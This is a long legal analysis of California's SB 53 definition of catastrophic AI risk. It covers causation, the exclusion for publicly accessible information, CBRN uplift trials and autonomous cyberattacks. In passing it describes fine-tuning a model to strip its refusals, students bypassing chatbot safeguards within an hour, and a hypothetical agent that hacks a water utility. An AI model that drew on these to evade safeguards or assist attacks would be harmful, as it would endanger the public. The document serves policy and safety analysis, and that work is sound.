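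That argument relies heavily on one badly drafted clause. The rule against surplus words is a guide, and courts set it aside when a statute plainly repeats itself for reassurance. California's Legislature also instructed courts to construe this act liberally to achieve its purposes. The industry's bare request for the exclusion also suggests that it was meant to reassure. The first reading is more likely to prevail, perhaps with the change of contributor as a small addition.

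### Agents, hacking tools and altered models

An agent program is ordinary code, often written by someone other than the model's developer, that gives a model a task, runs the commands the model writes, returns the results to it and repeats until the task is done. Suppose such an agent breaks into a water company and stops the pumps. The program and the model are both but-for causes, because the model alone would have produced only text and the program alone would have had no commands to run.

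The Judicial Council of California's jury instruction *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025) provides that a defendant cannot avoid responsibility just because something else was also a substantial factor in causing the harm. The developer also cannot easily object that a stranger combined the model with other software, because the act's definition of deployment includes making a model available for that purpose. The exclusion would help the developer only if the model's role was peripheral, for example if it wrote the daily summary of an attack that a fixed script carried out.

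Ordinary hacking tools are a harder case, because they can do a lot of damage without a model. Criminals and professional testers use the same free programs to scan networks and guess passwords. If a model runs a scanner across thousands of networks, picks out the few with a weakness and changes its approach when an attempt fails, it has made the choices that led to the harm. It is less clear whether a model that types one well-known command has materially contributed.

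The Supreme Court of California, borrowing an example from a treatise on torts, described throwing a lighted match into a forest fire as an insignificant contribution. A model that adds a few login attempts to an attack already well under way also contributes insignificantly. But a model that launches a destructive worm that nobody else was about to launch makes a significant contribution, even if the command is simple.

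In the last case, a developer publishes a model's weights and a stranger fine-tunes the model (trains it further) so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. A modified model is not a model combined with other software, so the exclusion doesn't seem to apply and only the main clause matters. Deployment includes making a model available for "modification". If the stranger only removed the refusals, the dangerous ability came from the original training, and the developer's contribution looks material. If the stranger also trained the model on a large specialised collection of virology data, the developer's share is smaller.

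The incident must also involve "a frontier model". The altered model should still qualify unless the new training makes it too specialised to be a general-purpose model, because the computing for the original training run counts towards the threshold. But if the stranger uses the original model's answers to train a much smaller one, the small model probably falls below the threshold of 10^26 operations, which would put the same attack outside the definition.

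According to the law blog Inside Global Tech, SB 1047 set a numerical cutoff for fine-tuning at three times 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. SB 53 has no such cutoff, and it also lacks the exemption that industry groups requested for models that outsiders have substantially modified. A good reason not to read that exemption into the law is that it would leave nobody with a duty to consider altered versions. The outsiders who modify a model are not frontier developers, because that term covers only those who themselves use, or intend to use, enough computing to reach SB 53's threshold.

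### Who has to prove it, and when

Before a release, the developer decides what harm its activity might contribute to, and nobody has to prove causation. The Attorney General can challenge that decision only indirectly, for example by showing that the company did not publish a compliant framework, broke its own framework or made a false statement. None of these claims requires an actual injury.

After a disaster, causation must be proved in something like the tort sense. A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, and in that time it must work out whether its model contributed. Industry groups objected, in their letter to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that all the facts may not be known so soon. The act eases this problem by allowing amended reports. A company could also argue that it has not discovered a critical safety incident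 until it knows that its model materially contributed, which would let a slow investigation delay the deadline. The purpose of early warning counts against that argument, but the text does not rule it out.

The act does not assign the burden of proving causation if the developer stays silent and the Attorney General sues. Under the ordinary rule, the Attorney General, as plaintiff, would have to show that the developer's activity materially contributed to the harm, and a judge might require expert testimony because the question is so far from common experience. The whistleblower provisions in AGORA's text of the act support this reading, since the Legislature expressly shifted the burden to the employer there and wrote nothing similar for causation.

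California's courts are also reluctant to shift that burden themselves. According to a commentary on JD Supra, the trial judge in the asbestos case made the manufacturers disprove causation, but the state's Supreme Court rejected this even though nobody could trace the fibres.

It is less clear who must prove an exclusion. A court could treat it as part of the definition, which the Attorney General must prove in full, or as an exception for the developer to establish. For harm done with other software, the question hardly matters if the exclusion only clarifies the main clause, because the Attorney General must prove material contribution anyway. If the exclusion is a separate limit, the developer might have to show that its model did not materially contribute to the harm.

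The developer would often hold the evidence of what its model contributed. When customers use a model on the developer's servers, the developer may have logs of their prompts and the model's answers, which the Attorney General would need a subpoena to see. When an attacker runs a downloaded copy on their own computer, the developer has no logs, and neither side may be able to show what the model contributed unless investigators recover that computer.

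## The exclusion for publicly accessible information

Section 22757.11(c)(2)(A) excludes the risk from information that a model outputs if the public can get the same information "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A developer may therefore argue that its model only repeated public information, even if it can't deny that the model contributed materially to a possible attack.

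### Information and assistance

The exclusion covers "information", but the first behaviour listed in the definition is "expert-level assistance" with a CBRN weapon. Courts usually presume that different words in the same definition have different meanings, and "information" seems to be the narrower term. A recipe is information, for example, while a friend who looks at a cook's curdled sauce and tells her how to save it is giving assistance, although the advice is also information and is probably in many cookbooks.

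The difference is clearer when a model acts. AGORA's text of the act describes an AI model as a system whose outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments", so an output can be an action, such as a command that deletes a file. Because the exclusion covers only "information", it does not cover actions. If a model reads about a software flaw in a public database and then uses it to break into a hospital's network, the exclusion would not cover the break-in.

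Theft by false pretense is a stranger case because a model can commit it with text alone. Suppose an unsupervised model sends fake invoices to thousands of companies, using wording that matches templates fraudsters share online. The risk comes from sending the invoices to people who will pay them, so it would be absurd to exempt a developer who argued that the model had only output public information.

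So the exclusion matters mostly for CBRN weapons, where the listed behaviour can consist entirely of telling people things.

### What counts as publicly accessible

The exclusion covers "publicly accessible" information, which is a weaker condition than "widely known", so a document can qualify even if nobody has read it. SB 1047 limited its version to information an ordinary person could reasonably obtain. SB 53 has no such limit, so a 1950s report in the basement of one public library seems to qualify.

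Information behind a paywall is probably still publicly accessible, since anybody with a credit card can buy a journal article. A better test than price might be whether the owner screens the people who ask for the information. Under that test, a database that sells only to verified laboratories is not publicly accessible, and neither is an invitation-only forum, even if it is free and has ten thousand members.

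The exclusion is harder to apply to foreign-language material. A thesis in Russian is as accessible as one in English, but an English reader needs a translation, and the translator may itself be a foundation model. A general chatbot is a foundation model, but a program that can only translate is not, because the act's definition requires a model to be adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Whether the thesis counts as publicly accessible could therefore depend on which tool the reader uses, which legislators probably did not intend. It would be simpler to treat the thesis as public and ask separately whether a Russian thesis and an English answer have a similar form.

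The exclusion has no exception for leaked or stolen documents. The next exclusion covers only "lawful" activity of the federal government, so legislators knew how to require lawfulness and didn't do so here. Under a literal reading, a secret manual becomes publicly accessible when somebody posts it on an open website. That makes some sense, since an attacker can read the manual whether or not the leak was legal. This reasoning is weaker if the site removed the manual after an hour, because an attacker may no longer be able to read it.

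The statute is also unclear about when the information has to be public. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* paraphrases the exclusion as covering information "already publicly available", which suggests that it must be public before the model provides it. The statute's own word is "otherwise", which sets no date. If a model gives an answer in March that no public source contains, and a scientist publishes the same thing in September, the developer might argue that the risk stopped counting as catastrophic in September.

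A developer could even bring this about itself. A commenter on *My takes on SB 1047* concluded that people should publish all kinds of useful but potentially harmful information in a form anybody could understand, so that a model's version of it would no longer count. SB 53's exclusion doesn't rule this out. A company that published a plain guide to something dangerous would do more harm than its chatbot, yet it would reduce the chatbot's catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

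### A source other than a foundation model

A small model that anybody can download can't serve as the public source any more than a rival's chatbot can, because the act's definition of a foundation model has no minimum size. The law firm O'Melveny accurately paraphrases the requirement as a "non-foundation-model source". The explainer *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* instead says the exclusion covers information accessible "without a frontier model". Under that wording, a developer could cite any model that took less than 10^26 operations to train as the public source.

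The difference is large because models improve in steps. Suppose that 10 in 100 amateurs could finish a difficult task with a library and a search engine, and that each new generation of chatbots raises the figure by 5. If developers could compare each model with the generation before, none would have to assess an increase of more than 5. After six generations, 40 in 100 amateurs could do the task, but no developer would have had to assess the full rise of 30. SB 53 rules out other models as a baseline, so the sixth developer has to compare its model with the library and the search engine, as the first did.

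The earlier bill, SB 1047, let a developer claim this exclusion for information available from any model too small for the bill to cover. A commenter on *My takes on SB 1047* argued that those models already put nearly all existing information within an ordinary person's reach, so it looked almost as if a covered model would have to do new intellectual work before its answers counted.

The looser rule has some merit. If a downloadable model already gives a dangerous answer, nobody can recall that model, and another chatbot that gives the same answer may add almost no danger. SB 53 still requires the new chatbot's developer to assess that risk. But the new chatbot may have far more users or explain the answer better, and the developer's obligations are mostly limited to an assessment and a summary.

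Many search engines now put an answer written by a foundation model above the list of links. Of the two, only the links can count as a public source.

The act also doesn't settle whether the exclusion covers model output that a website republishes. For example, someone might paste a chatbot's answer into a public forum. The exclusion applies if "source" means the place where a reader finds the information, since the forum is a source other than a foundation model, but not if "source" means where the information came from.

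The first meaning fits the grammar better, because the wording is "accessible … from a source", and people access a forum. But it would leave the phrase with little effect. Users constantly paste model output onto the web, so an answer that no public source contained when a model was released might be on a forum a week later, and the next developer could rely on the forum. The second meaning avoids this problem but is hard to apply, because pages don't reliably show who or what wrote them. Some pages also combine human and chatbot work. A chemist who tests a chatbot's idea in a laboratory and publishes the results is presumably the source of those results, while someone who only corrects the chatbot's spelling presumably isn't the source of the text. A cutoff date that automatically counted only pages from before chatbots were common would have been crude but workable, but the act doesn't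 have one.

### Two readings of "substantially similar form"

Most of what a model writes rests on facts that are public somewhere. The difficult question is whether the exclusion covers an answer that assembles many of those facts and fits them to one person's problem. There are two main ways to read it:

- On the item-by-item reading, somebody checks each piece of information against public sources, and every piece that turns up drops out.
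- On the whole-assistance reading, somebody looks at the help as a whole and asks whether the public can get comparable help from anything other than a foundation model.

A car repair shows how much a model's help can differ from the public information it draws on. A woman who has never done more than change a tyre wants to rebuild the automatic gearbox of a 1970s car, and a model guides her through it over two weekends. The bolt settings are in a scanned workshop manual, a video shows the order of the clutch plates, and a thread on a German owners' forum recommends a replacement for a seal that the manufacturer no longer makes. The model puts forty such facts in order and leaves out those that apply to other versions of the gearbox. It identifies a backwards plate in one of her photographs. When the finished gearbox slips in third gear, the model tells her which valve to clean.

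On the item-by-item reading, the exclusion applies because all forty facts are public. On the whole-assistance reading, it doesn't apply because none of the sources gives a beginner the help the model gave her. The manual assumes a trained mechanic, the video shows a slightly different gearbox, and the forum thread is about one seal.

| What the model gives her | Item-by-item reading | Whole-assistance reading |
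|---|---|---|
| One page of the workshop manual, reworded | Drops out | Drops out |
| Forty public facts, in the right order for her gearbox | Probably all drop out | Stays in, unless a comparable guide exists |
| Thirty-nine public facts and one measurement that no source gives | Only the measurement stays in | Stays in as a whole |
| Corrections based on her photographs | Unclear, since the general rule is public but its application to her gearbox is not | Stays in, unless the public can get similar live help |

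In the third row, if the gearbox won't work without the missing measurement, that measurement might be a material contribution by itself. The item-by-item reading would then give the same result as the other reading.

The item-by-item reading also depends on how finely someone divides the answer. The manual says to clean the valve if the gearbox slips. The diagnosis that this valve, and not one of the three other likely causes, is making a user's gearbox slip is also information, and it isn't in the manual or anywhere else. A developer that wants a short list of risks will describe its model's output in more general terms than a critic will.

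Human experts pose a difficulty for the whole-assistance reading. A mechanic is a source other than a foundation model, so if anybody can hire one to stand in the garage for two weekends, the woman could have got the same tailored help elsewhere, and the exclusion might apply. It would rarely apply to weapons, because most experts would refuse to help. *My takes on SB 1047* argued that, under the earlier bill, if all human experts would refuse on principle to give some advice, a model's giving it probably counts against the developer. A commenter added that translating the jargon of weapons research would probably not be a material contribution if unscrupulous experts were easy to find and cheap to hire.

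"Comparable" is also a matter of degree. The essay suggested a rough scale based on a terrorist's costs. Advice no better than a web search wouldn't count, and advice that halved the cost of a weapon probably wouldn't either, since a determined terrorist would pay double. Advice that made the weapon a hundred times cheaper probably would. The essay was applying SB 1047's exclusion and causal test together, so the scale doesn't carry over exactly to SB 53, but a court using the whole-assistance reading would need something like it.

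### Arguments for the exclusion

The exclusion is usually justified by marginal risk, but it also saves companies pointless work. Any frontier model can describe the hazardous reactions in a chemistry textbook, and a report that listed them all would make any new information hard to find.

That second argument is weaker than it looks, because other parts of the definition would usually exclude textbook material anyway. Reciting a textbook is hardly "expert-level assistance", and it would rarely make a material contribution to an attack. The exclusion is therefore mostly redundant in easy cases. It matters more in hard cases, such as a very good explanation of scattered specialist papers, where its justification is most doubtful. Developers might still value the certainty it gives them, since finding a passage in a textbook is easier than arguing about what counts as expert-level.

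The free-speech argument came up in the discussion of SB 1047. A commenter on *My takes on SB 1047* imagined a brilliant teacher whose online bioengineering videos are widely praised and teach the founders of many new companies. One viewer uses what he learned to make a weapon and kills people. The commenter argued that Americans wouldn't hold the teacher liable, because they protect speech strongly, and found it senseless that the law would punish the maker of a language model that explains the same things equally well.

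Another commenter answered that the comparison leaves out how a model teaches. A video gives every viewer the same lesson, whereas a chatbot privately answers one person's questions about their own project. If the teacher had coached the killer one to one, the police would reasonably check whether the teacher was an accomplice. The same commenter doubted that any layperson had ever carried out a large CBRN attack without expert help with the hard parts, although videos and textbooks have been available for years. That is some evidence that public facts alone have not been enough, but the commenter acknowledged that it could also be because very few laypeople have wanted to try.

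The argument has less force against SB 53 than it had against SB 1047, because SB 53 doesn't make a developer liable for what somebody did with an explanation or forbid the model to give one. It does require the developer to write about the risk, and a company could object to that on free-speech grounds too, since freedom of speech includes some freedom to stay silent. The exclusion reduces what the company has to write, which may make the act slightly easier to defend in court, but the same objection would apply to the rest of the company's report.

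### Arguments against it

The main objection to the exclusion is that the danger may lie in assembling and explaining public facts. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described this danger in its account of biological weapons, attributing the risk to models "synthesizing expertise from different fields" and passing it on in an accessible form. It cited a classroom exercise at MIT in which students tested whether chatbots could help people without specialist training create dangerous pathogens. Within an hour, the students had bypassed the safeguards, and the chatbots had named four candidate pathogens and produced detailed protocols.

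The exercise is weaker evidence than it sounds because the committee mentions no second group that had only a search engine, so its account doesn't show how much the chatbots added. The exercise does show what worried the committee. On the item-by-item reading, the definition would exclude many of those risks whenever the separate facts were public.

Defenders of the exclusion can reply that nearly all teaching consists of selecting and explaining public facts. If tailored explanation is enough to defeat it, the exclusion covers almost nothing, because a chatbot's answer to a particular person rarely has an equivalent elsewhere. This objection is fair against an extreme version of the whole-assistance reading, but it is less serious if "substantially" allows for differences that don't matter, such as a friendlier tone or a better summary. A reworded page of the manual would then still be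 excluded.

Under the item-by-item reading, a developer can check whether the exclusion applies by searching public sources for each fact, but the whole-assistance reading may require an experiment comparing people who use the model with people who have only the internet. The developer chooses the method, and a search that finds every separate fact will usually favour the developer. Outsiders might not see the developer's comparison with public information, because the act lets a developer redact its published documents when public safety or trade secrets require it, and a list of sources on weapons is an obvious thing to redact. The developer must describe the kind of redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns permit, and must keep the unredacted version for five years, so the Attorney General could ask for it later.

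### How a court might choose

Two rules of interpretation favour a narrow exclusion. The act provides that it must be construed liberally to achieve its purposes, and courts generally read exceptions narrowly, especially in laws that protect the public. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the exclusion among the "exemptions" that the September amendments added, which supports treating it as an exception under the second rule.

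A developer can answer both arguments. The exclusion is part of the definition, so a court could treat it as marking the limit of the term rather than as an exception. The penalty of up to $1 million per violation is a reason to read unclear wording in companies' favor. In AGORA's text, one finding concerns the need to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems, while another concerns the need to balance the technology's benefits against "the potential for material risks". A court that construes the act liberally would therefore still have to decide which purpose to serve.

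The wording probably matters more than the canons. If legislators had wanted to exclude every public fact, they could have stopped at "otherwise publicly accessible". They added "in a substantially similar form", which adds little on the item-by-item reading. The phrase might stop a developer from pointing to raw data when its model explained what the data meant, but that already means accepting that explanation can change the form. The committee's paraphrase, "substantially the same form", is even stricter. However, the word "information" favors the item-by-item reading, because it is an odd choice for a test of combined help.

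The whole-assistance reading seems better, though not by a wide margin. A court could reach a similar result without adopting it by excluding the separate facts but holding that selecting and ordering them, and troubleshooting, are assistance rather than information. The gearbox facts would be excluded as public, but the diagnosis from the photograph would remain part of the risk.

Until a court decides, the uncertainty affects employees as well as companies, because the whistleblower provisions contain the same exclusion. If a safety researcher reports that a model can coach a beginner through making a weapon, the company might reply that each separate fact is available in a library. The researcher is protected only with "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger results from a catastrophic risk, and it isn't clear whether a reasonable but mistaken reading of the exclusion would be enough.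 The Institute for Law & AI already worries that the definition is so hard to apply that it will discourage people from coming forward. Its concern was mainly the difficulty of estimating harm, but a cautious employee would also have to judge whether the exclusion applies.

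## CBRN weapons: when a model's help counts as more than public information

A model's help with a CBRN weapon counts as a catastrophic risk only if it is expert-level and falls outside the public-information exclusion. A few experiments, most of them in biology, bear on both conditions. The results differ a lot depending on whether people worked at a laboratory bench or at a computer.

### Two conditions and one kind of experiment

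Help can meet either condition without meeting the other. A model that repeats a review article by a leading virologist may be giving expert-level help, but the exclusion applies because the article is public. A clumsy idea that nobody has published falls outside the exclusion but isn't expert-level help.

One of two ways to test for expert-level help is to have specialists grade the model's answers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for how companies report chemical and biological tests, includes sample wording for such a test. It treats a model as worrying if it gives "PhD-level advice on specialized laboratory techniques" in a form that people with no more than an undergraduate science degree can follow.

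The other way is an uplift trial. Researchers give one group the internet and a model, give another group only the internet, and compare what each group manages to do. The internet-only group is the closest match in the experimental literature to the statute's baseline, because its members can use the open web but no foundation model. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) even blocked the AI summaries that appear above search results.

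A control group is an inexact test of the exclusion because it shows what people found and used in a limited time, while the exclusion depends on what is accessible, even if nobody finds it. Hong and colleagues also barred their control group from emailing anyone or posting questions on forums, so its members couldn't consult human experts, who may count as a public source.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

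Hong and colleagues ran the largest of these trials in a physical laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques and held 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that is not known to cause disease. The instructions gave goals but no methods.

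Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. On growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further through the work, doing better at 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

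The trial was too small for success rates this low. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that people with models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that models helped at all.

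For the three core tasks together, the same analysis gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Applied to the control group's 6.6 successes in 100, that ratio implies about 9 in 100 with a model, though anything from 5 to 16 would fit the data. A developer could therefore cite the low end and a critic the high end without misrepresenting the trial.

### What a null result is worth under the statute

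A developer could cite the trial as evidence that its model makes no material contribution to an attack, since novices with models finished no more often than novices without them. That is a reasonable use of the main result for average novices and mid-2025 models. The pooled estimate gives the argument less support. Its ratio of 1.42 implies that about 30% of the successes with a model would not have happened without it. At 2.62, the top of the interval, the share is 62%, which would satisfy even a strict but-for test.

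The exclusion depends on whether the public can get similar information elsewhere, and the same result is weaker evidence of that because two groups can tie for other reasons. In the core task that was hardest to get advice on, the models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so part of the tie came from bad answers. A later model that got those answers right might break the tie even if the public information stayed the same.

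The control group's successes are better evidence for the developer. Five people with almost no laboratory experience completed the core tasks using search engines and videos, so public sources are enough for some people. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and an inventory of materials and simplified some of the work. They caution that the results do not show that participants could set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project alone.

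The trial also provides little evidence about models released since. The researchers warned against treating it as an estimate of worst-case risk. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still cites the trial and describes the evidence on novices in the laboratory as mixed. It also reports that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. That finding is about the quality of the guidance and doesn't show how many novices could follow it.

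A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory had the opposite result. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model and the internet succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. With groups this small, one person's result changes a group's success rate by 20 percentage points. Specialists also helped anyone who got stuck, so the control group had more help than public information alone would provide.

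### Work at a computer

The gains are much larger for tasks done entirely on a computer than for lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming exercises, some of which took up to 13 hours. The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet, but that figure compares odds. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with models, roughly a threefold gain.

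On a test of troubleshooting in virology, novices with models scored 0.277, novices with the internet 0.051, and specialists with the internet 0.222. Novices with models outscored specialists on three of the four question sets that had specialists' scores. The comparison somewhat favors the novices because the specialists had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Even so, these scores are the most direct published support for calling a model's help expert-level, judged by what a user achieves with it.

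Trials that compare people using a model with people using only the internet don't settle whether the exclusion applies. If the exclusion is applied to each piece of information separately, a developer could concede that the model produced the whole gain and still argue that every answer was already published. If it is applied to the model's assistance as a whole, the gap between the two groups would be strong evidence that the internet offers nothing comparable.

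In one exercise in the study, the researchers gave everyone the published paper on which a virology design problem was based, and the gap between the groups disappeared. The control group scored 0.582 and the group with models scored 0.534, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providing the paper turned a literature search into a reading exercise. If so, much of what a model adds on problems like this one is finding the right paper, which a good librarian could also do. The evidence is thin, though, because the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions and the models sometimes refused to answer.

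An older RAND Corporation experiment, using models from the summer of 2023, had 15 teams plan biological attacks, some with models and some with only the internet. It found no significant difference between the two groups in how workable their plans were.

### Skill that nobody writes down

Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and rarely put into words, such as how to tell at a glance whether cells are healthy. The exclusion for public information can't cover a skill that no public source conveys. If a model taught such a skill, its help would still fall within the definition, provided the help was expert-level.

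Hong and colleagues found that people could learn more of this skill from the internet than expected. More than half of the control group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had thought would be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. YouTube is a source other than a foundation model, so a developer could fairly treat much of this skill as public information.

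Models have been poor at helping with the physical side of lab work. In early runs at Los Alamos, a version of ChatGPT that used sound and video kept telling volunteers to press a red button that their machines didn't have. Romero-Severson and colleagues didn't see this problem with o1, though users found its answers so long that they slowed the work. In the Cambridge trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a photograph, so they never got the kind of advice on their own samples that a mentor could give but a video couldn't.

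Robots may make some of this skill unnecessary. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests models on tasks that combine biology with programming. In one trial, an OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which joined pieces of DNA. Leading models matched or beat human specialists on the computer-based tests. Because the exclusion doesn't cover actions, a developer whose model runs laboratory equipment would struggle to rely on it, even if every step comes from a manual.

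### Help for people who are already experts

The definition doesn't limit who receives the help, so helping a trained microbiologist counts as much as helping a beginner. Trials on novices can't measure help to specialists, and a trial with only a few specialists can miss it. Suppose 95 beginners and five specialists attempt a difficult procedure, and that without a model, 5% of the beginners and 40% of the specialists succeed. If a model doesn't help the beginners but raises the specialists' success rate to 60%, the overall rate rises from 6.75% to 7.75%. The trial would almost certainly miss a change that small, even though the specialists' success rate rose by half.

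Specialists matter because they already have the practical skill that novices lack. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points in particular to experts in neighbouring fields, who may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. But a microbiologist can also find and understand far more in a library than a novice can, so the same answer from a model might substantially help one reader and tell another nothing new. The act doesn't say which reader to use when comparing a model's help with public information. Because the exclusion refers to what is publicly accessible, the text slightly favours developers who argue for the most expert reader.

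### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

Trials outside biology are rare. The largest, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, covers all four CBRN fields. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 people with little or no relevant training wrote attack plans. Some had an unreleased model, some had an ordinary search engine, and one group wrote with the search engine on the first day and revised with the model on the second. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

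The researchers separately tested two things that SB 53 also treats as separate conditions. Specialists rated whether the model's instruction was as good as that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. The researchers then compared plans written with the model's help to plans written with a search engine. They called the improvement material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans.

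| Field | Instruction rated expert-level or better | Material improvement over a search engine | Estimated chance that a plan written with the model delivers a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No | 11% |
| Biological | 19% | No | 7% |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes | 23% |
| Nuclear | 26% | No | 8% |

The chemical result shows how a model's help could meet one condition but not the other. Specialists rated most of the instruction expert-level, yet the plans were not materially better than those written with a search engine. On these results, a developer could admit that its model gives expert-level help with chemical weapons and still have a good argument that the public can get comparable help elsewhere. It would have to make that argument carefully, because a test this strict can miss a real improvement. The model's help with the practical side of revised chemical plans, rather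 than the science, came close to the researchers' threshold.

In the radiological field, both conditions point towards coverage. Amazon responded by training the model further and updating its content filters. It reports that the altered model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The study leaves out some risks that the statute covers. It set a goal of at least 100 casualties, while SB 53's threshold is more than 50. It also didn't measure property damage, which may be the more likely route to a radiological catastrophe, since contamination can make a city district unusable without killing many people. Nobody carried out the plans, so the percentages in the last column are specialists' guesses.

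The public baseline also varies by type of weapon. Romero-Severson and colleagues contrast nuclear threats, which governments can restrain by controlling fissile material, with biological ones, which people can grow and copy using common equipment. In biology, the knowledge is largely published and skill is the main barrier. A developer therefore has a lot of literature to cite under the exclusion, but good coaching from a model could still contribute materially.

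Nuclear weapons are nearly the reverse, because much of the knowledge about their design is secret. United States law treats such information as classified from the moment anybody produces it, even a private person. If a model worked out a correct design detail on its own, there could be no lawful public source to match it, so the exclusion would not help its developer. But nobody can build a nuclear weapon without fissile material, however good the instructions, so the risk is less likely to be "foreseeable and material". Gupta and colleagues gave their nuclear participants a smuggling scenario for much the same reason. Help with smuggling would probably count as help in the "creation" of a weapon, though a developer could argue that moving material is only a preparation for creating one.

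Secrecy also makes the assessment hard. A company can search to see whether an answer is public, but staff without security clearances can't check whether the answer is correct, and an incorrect answer is not expert-level help. The public may see very little of any nuclear assessment after redactions for national security.

### How companies choose the baseline

Before SB 53 existed, companies had their own ways of discounting public information. Anthropic has run small trials with novices. Gupta and colleagues list an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues say the results for acquiring biological weapons contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, but they criticise such trials for using very small groups of perhaps eight to ten people.

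OpenAI's published threshold comes close to the statute's baseline. As quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to create known threats. The comparison is with the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, so OpenAI can't discount a new model's help because last year's model already gave it. But a guide posted online in 2024 is a public source under SB 53 and wasn't available in 2021, so a model could reach "High" by giving help that SB 53 excludes. The "High" level also concerns help to novices, so a model that helped only specialists could pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53 without reaching it.

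OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives five criteria for deciding which capabilities to track, which apply before any threshold. One is that the risk must be "net new", which ordinarily means that people couldn't already create it without the technology. This resembles SB 53's public-information exclusion, but OpenAI applies the idea to whole categories of capability, while the exclusion applies to particular information. A category can be net new even though many of the individual answers in it are public.

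This kind of filter can leave out risks that the statute lists. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities as one of three areas. According to AiNews, nuclear and radiological risks are in a separate group that the company studies but doesn't yet track. SB 53 puts all four kinds of weapon in the same clause, and Gupta and colleagues found a material improvement only in the radiological field, though with a different company's model. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice, and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks. A developer that carried over only its tracked categories would need another reason to leave out the rest, such as evidence that its models couldn't pose a catastrophic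 risk there.

Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, distinguish known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from novel ones (CB-2). No public source describes a weapon that nobody has thought of, so a developer could rarely use the exclusion for CB-2, except perhaps by splitting the design into familiar parts. Much more has been published about CB-1, so the item-by-item reading might exclude most of that category, which includes weapons that have already killed people. That would be an odd result for a definition that refers to "expert-level assistance", since experts mostly assist people by explaining and applying what is already known. If legislators had cared only about new weapons, "novel" would have been the obvious word to use.

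Frameworks need not mention the exclusion, so a reader may have to infer a developer's use of it from the baseline in its thresholds, which are often vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and gave every one less than 25% for defining how much risk the company would accept. They also found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. That comparison doesn't fit the exclusion, because another company's foundation model can't be the public source.

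Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a comparison. In a 20-person trial of planning for biological weapons, the company compared its downloadable Beam model with another AI model, Kimi K3, and not with the internet alone. This design can show whether releasing Beam increases the risk in a world that already has Kimi K3, but not how much either model adds to a search engine and a library.

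Reflection AI may not have to answer that question under SB 53. By the report's formula, Beam's initial training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the act's threshold of 10^26. The reinforcement learning that followed used about 10,500 chips for four weeks. At the full speed the company quotes for its chips, that comes to less than 6 × 10^25 operations, so the total is probably below the threshold. If so, Beam isn't a frontier model, and its help with a weapon would fall outside the act's definition of catastrophic risk even if it were expert-level and available nowhere else.

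## Autonomous cyberattacks: human oversight and the billion-dollar threshold

SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out, whereas a model can help with a CBRN weapon just by answering questions. In AGORA's copy of the act, the second listed behaviour is conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

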